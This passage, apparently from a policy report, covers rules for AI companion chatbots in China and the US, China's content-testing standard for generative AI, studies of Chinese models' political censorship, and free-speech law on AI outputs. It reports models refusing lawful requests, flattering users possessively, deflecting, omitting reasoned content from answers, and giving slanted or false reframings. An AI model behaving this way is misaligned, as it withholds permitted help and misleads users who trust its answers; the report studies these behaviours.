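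Some English summaries, including Latham & Watkins' summary and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), describe the two-hour reminder as required only for dependent users. City-Yuwa's full text has it in a separate sentence that applies to all users, and Xinhua also lists it separately.

Providers must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial authorities before launching such a service, when they change it substantially, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators start with warnings and orders to correct the problem. Providers that refuse or commit a serious breach are fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. Fines of that size are unlikely to make a large technology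 company change a product. Companies have a stronger reason to comply because regulators can also order a service to close, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

### How the final text differs from the draft

The regulator's December 2025 draft had a much vaguer scope. As translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, it applied to any service that imitated human traits and engaged in "emotional interactions". Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, pointed out that almost any chatbot will do this if a user starts talking about feelings. The final version added the word "sustained" and the list of excluded services.

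The final measures also eased several burdens on companies. The draft would have required separate consent before a company trained a model on any conversation with a user, while the final text requires it only for sensitive personal information. The draft would also have required a human operator to take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining what the user thought was a private conversation could make things worse. The final measures drop the takeover and are less specific about how companies must intervene. They also drop a ban on imitating the relatives of elderly users, so an elderly widower may talk to a simulation of his late wife if the service meets the other requirements.

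The final text is stricter than the draft in other respects. The draft allowed emotional companions for minors with a guardian's consent, while the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for minors altogether. It also adds fines, as well as wording about excessive catering that does not appear in the translated draft.

Around the start date, three of China's largest chatbot services withdrew features. Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, according to Sixth Tone. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that Alibaba's Qwen would disable human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and its remaining agent functions on 15 July, and that ByteDance's Doubao would also switch off its agents on 15 July. Doubao's notice to users cited only "product function adjustments", so the link with the new measures is a strong inference from the timing.

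These agents were characters that the companies or their users had created, including tutors and assistants as well as companions. If the companies acted because of the measures, they removed much that the measures allow. AI companionship continued in China after the closures. Doubao gave its users three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang, and Sixth Tone reports that other chatbots had an influx of users and began asking for identity documents. The measures seem to have pushed companions out of general-purpose chatbots and into specialised apps that check users' identities.

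### California, New York and the GUARD Act

American laws on companion chatbots mostly require operators to tell users certain things and don't restrict the chatbot's expressions of affection. New York's law, the first, took effect in November 2025. It defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. The operator must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. It must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, so a three-day violation could cost an operator more than China's largest fine.

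California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person might otherwise mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must make this disclosure regardless, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the user to engage in sexual conduct. Operators must also maintain and publish a suicide protocol, and annual reports begin in July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. People harmed by a violation can sue for an injunction and damages.

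Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 the same day he vetoed a stricter bill. According to DLA Piper (2025), that bill would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct, and Newsom thought it might amount to banning children from using chatbots. He has since moved some way towards the vetoed bill. In September 2026 he signed a set of children's bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026). At the start of that year, the Future of Privacy Forum had found no state bill that would set such limits. Another 2026 bill, SB 300, would tighten SB 243's duty to keep sexual content from minors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

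The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than either state. In its original form, it would make companies verify chatbot users' ages and would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. Every chatbot would have to state that it is an AI system at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that, and could not claim to be a person or a licensed professional. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that encouraged suicide could face a fine of up to $100,000.

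The GUARD Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The House of Representatives passed a broader children's online safety package in June, but differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

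Xin, the Fudan researcher, compares the two countries in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese draft and the two state laws. In her account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide what relationship they want with it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and is meant to build values into the product. This describes New York's law well but fits the GUARD Act badly, because a ban on companions for everyone under 18 leaves teenagers no choice. China's own ban for minors is narrower and covers only intimate relationships.

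### Whether a chatbot may claim to be conscious

All of these rules can require a chatbot's operator to tell users that they are not talking to a human. That statement is true whatever one thinks about machine minds. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants developers to do more. In his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he argued that no evidence showed existing systems were conscious, but that developers could build one that seemed conscious within two or three years. It would need only fluent speech, a long memory, an empathetic personality, apparent goals of its own and a habit of describing its experiences. Suleyman expects some people to believe so firmly that such a system is conscious that they campaign for its rights and even its citizenship, while many humans and animals still need protection.

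Suleyman asks companies not to claim that their systems are conscious or encourage users to think so. He says that a chatbot should not profess jealousy, shame or a wish to go on living, and that developers should build in moments that break the illusion of consciousness. He proposes this as an industry norm. A law to the same effect would have to deal with fiction, because a user writing a play about a frightened robot needs the robot to say it is frightened.

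The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that an artificial system should instead prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. A designer can fail by making an unfeeling program seem to suffer or by making a system that can suffer seem unfeeling. If nobody knows whether a system has feelings, training it to say "I have no feelings" presents an open question as settled. A user who believes that statement has been misled, just as a user who believes "I love you" may have been.

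Ethan Perez and Robert Long add a practical objection to forced denials in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). They hope that developers might one day train models to report accurately on their own internal states. A model trained to give a compulsory answer about consciousness would be useless for this purpose, whichever answer it was. But Perez and Long think that current models' statements about their feelings are unreliable, because the models learned from text in which humans describe their own feelings. This supports at least half of what Suleyman wants. When an AI companion says "I missed you", that is poor evidence that it missed the user, and the company selling the subscription profits if the user believes it.

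A rule could forbid a chatbot from volunteering claims that it has feelings without requiring it to deny having them. If asked directly, the chatbot might say that it is an AI system, that it has no human life, and that researchers disagree about whether such systems could ever feel anything. Suleyman would probably reply that a lonely user will notice only the last part. He may be right about some users, but researchers could test this, and the objection seems a weak reason to require a denial that may be false.

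### One message under four sets of rules

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot, "You are the only one who understands me." The table shows what each set of rules would require in this case. For the GUARD Act, it uses the version its sponsors introduced.

| Rules | Adult user | User known to be under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI notice; a further pop-up if she seems excessively dependent; no excessive catering or inducing of dependence | The same, in a restricted mode; no virtual partner or relative |
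| California | AI notice only if she might reasonably think it human | AI notice, with a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| New York | Notice at the start and every three hours | The same as for an adult |
| GUARD Act | Notice at the start and every 30 minutes; no claim to be human | No companion |

Suppose the chatbot answers, "I always will. Other people don't see you the way I do." This reply is lawful under the state companion laws. New York requires the operator to remind her every three hours that she is not talking to a human, but it doesn't limit how possessive the chatbot can be between reminders. The GUARD Act would also allow the reply to an adult, though it would forbid "I know how you feel, my friends dropped me at school too", because the chatbot would in effect be claiming to have been a child.

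In China the same reply is risky because it both flatters the user and sets her against other people. Whether it is unlawful depends partly on whether Article 8 uses "and" or "or". If regulators must find actual damage to her relationships, one reply is very unlikely to be enough, and the developer would need to know about her life, which it sees only through her messages.

A more careful reply might be, "I'm glad it helps to talk here. Who else used to be good at listening to you?" This points her towards other people and probably satisfies everybody. But New York's law identifies a companion partly by unprompted questions about feelings like this one, so a general assistant that asked them habitually might fall under the law. A third reply, "I am a program and I don't understand you", breaks no rule, but no regime requires it, and it may hurt someone who has just confided in the assistant.

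The measures leave developers to guess how much flattery is "excessive". Cheng, Lee and colleagues offer one possible benchmark, the rate at which human advisers would endorse the same behaviour, but people go to an AI companion for more warmth than a panel of strangers would give them. A developer could set the limit at the human rate or 50% above it, and the measures do not indicate which is right.

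The second is dependence. The message might be a sign of it, a passing compliment, or a line that the user has typed every night for a month. Software that looks for dependence will often raise false alarms because strong attachment is rare in general use. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or 1,500 in every million. For each million users, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would raise about 1,350 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. On a companion app, the true share is surely higher, so fewer of the alarms would be false. A needless pop-up does little harm, but a needless call to someone's mother is more serious, and the Chinese measures could prompt one if the software mistakes a dark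 joke for a suicide threat.

董 and 汪 (2026) conclude in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final measures still need to define their terms more clearly and specify more clearly which companies they bind. Singer and Sheehan describe a test for "emotional interaction" that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on China's main cybersecurity standards committee, proposed during the drafting. A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising the user's emotions, the result affects its output, and it replies in a structured empathetic style. An ordinary assistant that answered our user with "That sounds lonely" might well meet two of them. The committee has invited proposals for a technical standard to accompany the measures, and developers will probably learn more about how much warmth is acceptable from that standard than from the measures themselves.

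## How China turns content rules into tests

China already has a technical standard of this kind for AI-generated content in general, which builds on Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The article requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids extremism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false or harmful information. Providers must prevent discrimination, respect people's privacy and reputation, and take steps to make outputs more accurate.

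The phrase "core socialist values" is too vague for an engineer to do much with. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025, turns the article containing that phrase into procedures and pass marks. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

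The standard is recommended rather than legally binding, but it may become binding in practice, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that companies need the regulator's approval before they launch a service that could shape public opinion. Companies use the standard to prepare their applications. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

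### The procedure in order

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, a category that covers the political prohibitions, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are wrongs against individuals, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate or useless output in sensitive services such as medical information.

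Before collecting training text from a source, such as a website, the provider examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains any of the first 29 risks, the provider must reject the source. It repeats the check after collection and filters everything it keeps. People then check a sample of 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be clean.

The provider also needs a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which it updates every week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for the other 14 risks. These minimums total only 2,500, so the provider decides what most of the library covers.

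Finally, the provider writes three banks of test questions and updates them every month. The standard's Appendix B sets out how to use them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it covers | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of outputs free of every risk |
| Must refuse | 500 | Core values and discrimination | 300 | At least 95% refused |
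| Must answer | 500 | Chinese politics, culture, history and similar topics | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With samples of the minimum size, a model can pass with 100 unacceptable outputs in 1,000, 15 answers to questions it should have refused, and 15 refusals of questions it should have answered. The content questions target the risks, so this doesn't mean that a tenth of everyday outputs may break the rules. Because the samples are small, a model can also pass by chance. One that refuses 7% of the bank of questions it should answer would still pass about one time in ten.

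Companies run these tests themselves or hire someone else to. Bit Wise reports that the authorities then run their own tests, and that provincial offices often demand higher scores. NetEase advises companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. This advice suggests that the published numbers are a minimum, though NetEase sells compliance services and so has some reason to recommend more compliance.

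The tests do little about over-trust. The core-values risks include "false and harmful information", but plain inaccuracy is tested only for sensitive services, with a minimum of 20 questions out of 2,000. A medical chatbot could get all 20 badly wrong and lose only one percentage point. For accuracy in general, assessors check that the provider has technical measures to improve it, but there is no pass mark.

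### Why some questions must be answered

Without the must-answer bank, a company could pass by making its model refuse everything. The model would score 100% on the must-refuse bank and probably do well on the content test, since a bare refusal contains nothing subversive or discriminatory. The standard therefore directs providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others.

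The must-answer bank has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Many of these topics also come up in the must-refuse bank, so a provider can't pass by blocking every message that mentions an ethnic group. Its model has to answer "Which ethnic groups live in Yunnan?" but refuse to write a leaflet calling for one of them to be driven out.

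This design is sensible, and any country that tests for refusals would need something like it. But the standard sets the topics and not the difficulty, so a company can fill the bank with easy questions like the one about Yunnan. Harder questions, such as why a particular government policy failed, may not appear in either bank, and the company then can't tell from its tests whether its model is too strict.

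### Categories that need political judgement

Some of the 31 risks, such as disclosing trade secrets, have fairly settled meanings, and lawyers can usually predict how a court would rule on them. "Harming the national image" is much harder to apply, partly because a true statement can do it. For example, if a user asks whether the tap water in a Chinese city is safe to drink and it isn't, an honest answer protects the user but may embarrass the country.

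Deciding what undermines "social stability" requires predicting how the public will react, and deciding what endangers the "national interest" requires a view of what that interest is. The standard defines neither term, and requires each provider to write its own criteria for recognising all 31 risks and to employ monitoring staff who keep up with national policy. Before a company can measure whether its model meets a 95% threshold, somebody has to decide which answers count as harmful to the national image.

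The rule on accuracy also leaves room for political judgement. It requires providers to bring outputs closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two usually agree, but a model that correctly reports an unpopular finding would satisfy only the first.

### What a filter does to a million messages

Even if everyone agreed on what to forbid, a filter would make mistakes. As with software that looks for emotional dependence, most of its alarms can be false when forbidden messages are rare. Suppose users send a million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are forbidden, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It blocks 950 forbidden messages, misses 50, and blocks 19,980 permitted ones, so more than 95% of its blocks are mistakes.

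If *b* is the share of messages that are forbidden, *c* the share of forbidden messages that the filter blocks, and *f* the share of permitted messages that it blocks, the filter makes *f*(1 − *b*) / (*cb*) mistaken blocks for every correct one. Here the ratio is about 21. The table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time.

| Case | Forbidden messages blocked | Permitted messages blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
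|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 950 | 19,980 | 95.5% |
| Filter catches 99%, not 95% | 990 | 19,980 | 95.3% |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.2%, not 2% | 950 | 1,998 | 67.8% |
| Filter wrongly flags 5%, not 2% | 950 | 49,950 | 98.1% |
| 1% of messages are forbidden, not 0.1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 67.6% |

Catching more of the forbidden messages hardly changes the share of flags that are wrong. Cutting wrongful flags to a tenth lowers that share a great deal, about as much as if forbidden messages were ten times as common. The 5% row uses the highest refusal rate that the Chinese standard allows on its bank of questions that a model must answer.

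The standard's tests would not reveal this problem, because they use equal numbers of forbidden and permitted questions. Given 300 of each, the filter in the starting case would block 285 forbidden questions and six permitted ones. Only about 2% of its blocks would be mistakes, and it would pass easily. In actual use, more than 95% of the same filter's blocks are mistakes, because almost all the questions are permitted.

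The filter still lets through 98% of permitted messages. Someone who sends 20 permitted messages a day would have one blocked every two or three days, which is annoying but bearable. Whether 21 mistaken blocks for each correct one is acceptable depends on what the correct block stops. Many people would accept that ratio to stop instructions for a nerve agent, but far fewer would accept it to stop a rude remark about a mayor.

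These rates are invented, and real ones vary widely. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models 2,967 questions about company reports. The eight Chinese models refused in 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08%), and the others never refused. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes Xi Jinping. Another Chinese model, GLM 5, refused questions about Ralph Lauren, apparently because the company's report mentions disruption from the Hong Kong protests.

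Even with an excellent wrongful-flag rate of 0.08%, about 46% of all blocks in the example above would be mistakes. Questions about revenue also have little to do with politics, so other users probably get more refusals. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Automated judgement of political text can be much less accurate. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that distinguished sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy. Filtering messages is a different task, but a filter that wrongly flagged 9% of permitted messages would block 90,000 of every million.

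### How Chinese models respond

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five other models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

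The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious about everything. But Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove that regulation caused the difference. ChatGLM, the only one of the four released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least often. Regulation could explain this, but so could ChatGLM's origins at a university. All of these models predate the 2025 standard, so the results cannot measure its effect.

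A better way to isolate political caution is to change only the setting of a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in invented places. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

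The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors removed calls for collective action more consistently than criticism.

But the models also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised the government. Many of those refusals look like mistakes under the standard's wording, since lawful criticism is neither obviously extreme nor an obvious attempt to produce illegal content. The models could tell the difference. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, three of the four recognised 95% of the criticism as involving no mobilisation, and the fourth refused part of the task.

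One plausible explanation is that a company risks more by answering a forbidden question than by refusing a permitted one, so it refuses when in doubt. Liu and colleagues cannot distinguish this explanation from others, such as training on state media or safety training that also affects political answers.

### Answers that avoid the subject

A deflection helps the user no more than a refusal, but a test that counts only refusals would score it as an answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models deflected 23% of the political requests, for example by directing users to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

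Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found something similar in DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning before it answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. It gave no response on 12 (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. The measure is crude, because an answer can repeat every keyword and still mislead, but it shows that the model sometimes left out material it had just produced.

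Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of a shift from refusing to reframing in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They asked models to describe politically sensitive pictures or introduce their subjects. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, explicit refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers that advanced the government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. In one such answer, a model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade".

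An AI model made these judgements, and human experts often disagreed about what counted as the government's framing. The four Qwen models also differ in size and design, and the study does not show that Alibaba changed them to pass a test. Still, the standard gives companies a reason to prefer such answers. An answer about a parade would help a model pass because it is not a refusal and contains nothing on the list of political prohibitions.

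This matters for over-trust because users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, while a fluent answer about a parade gives them no such warning.

Some of the slant would probably remain if China abolished its tests. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) traces part of it to state media in the text that models learn from, and finds that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The US government's AI testing centre found a similar difference in one Chinese model. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

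### What happens when people download the models abroad

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many models (the numbers learned in training), and anyone can download and run them. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face.

Some restrictions are in a company's service rather than its model, so they don't apply when the model is used elsewhere. Spörer found that Moonshot's own service for its Kimi K2.6 model refused 20 financial questions as "high risk", six of them about Nintendo. When he sent the same questions to the model through an intermediary, it answered all 20.

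Other restrictions remain when DeepSeek-R1 is run outside DeepSeek's own service. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran it this way and collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered its political restrictions. They had first removed any prompt that other companies' models treated as unsafe, so ordinary safety training does not explain the result. Because they kept only prompts that triggered the restrictions, the count does not show how often the restrictions occur. In 97% of cases, the model gave a stock statement favourable to China instead of a refusal. For instance, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

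The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication or force users to install an update. This also limits the Chinese regulator. It can expect a company in China to add keywords every week, but a copy downloaded abroad keeps whatever the model had learned when it was downloaded.

Foreign developers can retrain the models, though reports differ on how well this works. *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and that the new model did not inherit the censorship. For example, it described the detention of Uyghurs, which the DeepSeek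 model had denied.

Both findings may be right, since a model that is modified directly could keep habits that a different model does not pick up from the first model's outputs. CTGT tested only one pair of models. It also sells customised models to companies that worry about this question, although it says those products do not use Chinese models.

### Whether the rules work and whether they are just

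The stated aims of the Interim Measures are the healthy development of AI, national security, the public interest and the protection of citizens' rights. The measures commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. Many of the 31 listed risks would be uncontroversial in most countries, including incitement to terrorism, ethnic discrimination and invasion of privacy. The must-answer bank is also evidence that the regulator does not simply want models to stay silent. But the measures also encourage content that is "positive, healthy, inspiring, and morally wholesome", which goes well beyond preventing harm.

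China's method shows that a state can turn a vague article of law into something companies can test before launch, and can make them act on it. Pan and Xu describe an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies strengthened their filters for political and pornographic content. Another government could use the same steps with a different list. The question banks would probably work better if "giving a dangerous drug dose" replaced "harming the national image", because pharmacists mostly agree on the answers.

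The method would also have the same weaknesses with a different list. Most of a filter's blocks could still be mistakes. Companies that write their own test questions can make them easy, and a limit on refusals encourages evasive answers about drug doses as much as about politics.

None of this settles whether China's rules are just. A filter that made no mistakes would still keep users from reading that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and critics object to that more than to models refusing questions about Nintendo. People who think the state may restrict such material still have reason to worry about how often the models refuse ordinary criticism. Liu and colleagues point out that governments like China's have tolerated some criticism because they learn from it which policies and officials are failing.

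## How free-expression law limits rules on AI outputs

American and European courts, unlike Chinese courts, can strike down a content rule for violating freedom of expression, so an American or European government that wanted to copy China's method would have to defend its list of forbidden outputs before a judge. If the law forbade chatbots to write a limerick about a drunken president, for example, the judge would face the unusual question of whose freedom it restricts, because freedom of expression belongs to people and no person composed the chatbot's words.

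Lawyers have mostly considered whether free-expression law protects the company that built the chatbot, the user who speaks through it, or the user who reads its output. Hardly anyone argues that the model has rights of its own.

### The developer, the speaker and the listener

Most of this scholarship concerns the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Those who argue that outputs are the *developer's* speech compare an AI company to a newspaper editor. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that a company makes editorial choices when it selects its training data, sets the aims of its fine-tuning and decides what its model should refuse. He likens these to the choices the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms select and arrange posts.

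Salib (2024) argues in *AI outputs are not protected speech* that such choices do not make the company the speaker of each answer. Developers build a model to be able to produce almost any statement, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. Salib compares the model's outputs to a child's speech, which we do not treat as the parents' expression.

A developer's free-expression claim seems strongest for opinions and weakest for accidental errors. If a company instructs its chatbot to stay neutral on conscription, a law requiring chatbots to support conscription would override the company's decision on that subject. A wrong bus time doesn't express anything that anyone at the company decided. Accidental errors like this are also the outputs that over-trust makes most dangerous.

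Companies also have a reason not to press this claim too hard. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that a company that avoids calling itself the publisher of its chatbot's words can still deny being their publisher if someone sues it for defamation.

The *user's claim as a speaker* is strong once she adopts the words. If she posts the limerick under her own name, she is mocking the president, and it matters little that a program wrote the rhymes. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, count the user's right to speak among the reasons for protecting outputs. But most people who ask a chatbot when the polls close aren't trying to express anything. Salib argues that an answer to a question is not the questioner's speech, whether it comes from a human or a machine.

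The remaining possible rights-holder is the user, as a listener. Volokh and colleagues think users' rights probably matter more than the developer's, and Barthold lists eight Supreme Court cases that he reads as upholding a right to receive information. The most useful is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office withhold a Chinese magazine as communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's rights, so it did not need to decide whether a publisher in Beijing had any rights.

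However, people created that magazine, as well as the leaflets, films and advertisements in Barthold's other cases. Lawyers for Megan Garcia, whose lawsuit produced the first important American ruling on this question, argued that a listener's right derives from a human speaker's. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that her lawyers called AI outputs "probabilistic computations". The older cases did not have to decide this point, so they do not settle it.

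The listener's claim still seems the hardest of the three to dismiss. A commuter who finds an unsigned political leaflet on a train and later learns that a program wrote it has still received an argument she can accept or reject. It would be strange if the government could have confiscated the leaflet only because of its origin.

American law gives weaker protection to activities and tools that make speech possible, such as listening and loudspeakers, than to speech itself. Salib would place AI outputs in this category, which he says would give lawmakers "significant, but not limitless, discretion". His main concern is safety rules, such as those against models that help someone cause a pandemic. A ban on instructions for making a nerve agent would have a good chance in court even if outputs were fully protected, so the dispute over protection probably matters more for political opinions,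 disputed facts and lawful but offensive expression.

### Limits on viewpoint, on content and on neither

Sunstein (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that limits on AI raise free-speech problems when they restrict human speakers or listeners. A court then has to classify the limit, much as it would for any other medium.

| Kind of limit | Example | Usual treatment in American courts |
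|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint-based | Chatbots may not criticise conscription | Courts almost always strike it down |
| Content-based but neutral between viewpoints | Chatbots may not discuss conscription | Strict scrutiny: the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Content-neutral | Chatbots may not send unprompted messages after midnight | Intermediate scrutiny: an important interest, and not much more restriction than it requires |

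Some categories, such as fraud, defamation and misleading advertising, get little or no protection, so a government can restrict them without passing strict scrutiny.

China's ban on harming the national image would fall in the top row, since praise can never break it. A ban on excessive affection from a companion chatbot looks content-based, because an official has to read the messages to know whether the company broke the rule. Barthold expects most bans on companions for minors and on expert advice to fail strict scrutiny. Design rules are more likely to be upheld if they apply regardless of what the chatbot says, as a time limit does.

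Courts have also been more lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which goes to court to defend free speech, supports California's AI transparency law against a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. The institute argues in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* that governments should have substantial leeway to pass such laws. People who want strong protection for AI outputs can therefore accept some disclosure rules without contradicting themselves.

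### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, the company mainly argued that courts had repeatedly rejected suits against media companies over allegedly harmful speech, and that a win for Garcia would violate other users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

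Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, even though she had not decided whether the output was speech. In a footnote, she wrote that the chatbot is not a person and the Bill of Rights therefore does not protect it. The wording closely follows a 1983 appeals ruling about a cat whose owners exhibited it as able to talk. Goldman objects that nobody had claimed any rights for the chatbot.

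Conway's ruling left open whether outputs are speech, and it came at a stage when a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. Goldman, who thinks the decision is badly wrong, reads "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later with better arguments.

Conway also separated defects in the app from the "ideas or expressions" in it. Garcia could sue over defects such as the lack of age checks, as she might over a faulty appliance. Goldman thinks this line is illusory because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. He is right about some defects. A complaint that the chatbot was too loving is a complaint about its words, although a missing age check can be described without quoting a conversation. Courts that adopt Conway's distinction will have the same trouble as legislators who try to write design rules that don't in effect regulate content.

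No higher court reviewed her decision. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the free-speech group FIRE supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warning that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Lawyers in other cases can still cite the opinion, but it does not bind other courts.

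### xAI's challenge to Minnesota

The next important ruling will probably come from a case about images. In May 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" services, which let users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic picture that shows intimate parts the photo did not. Only one legislator voted against the law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). The company that offers the tool, not the user, pays a penalty of up to $500,000 for each violation.

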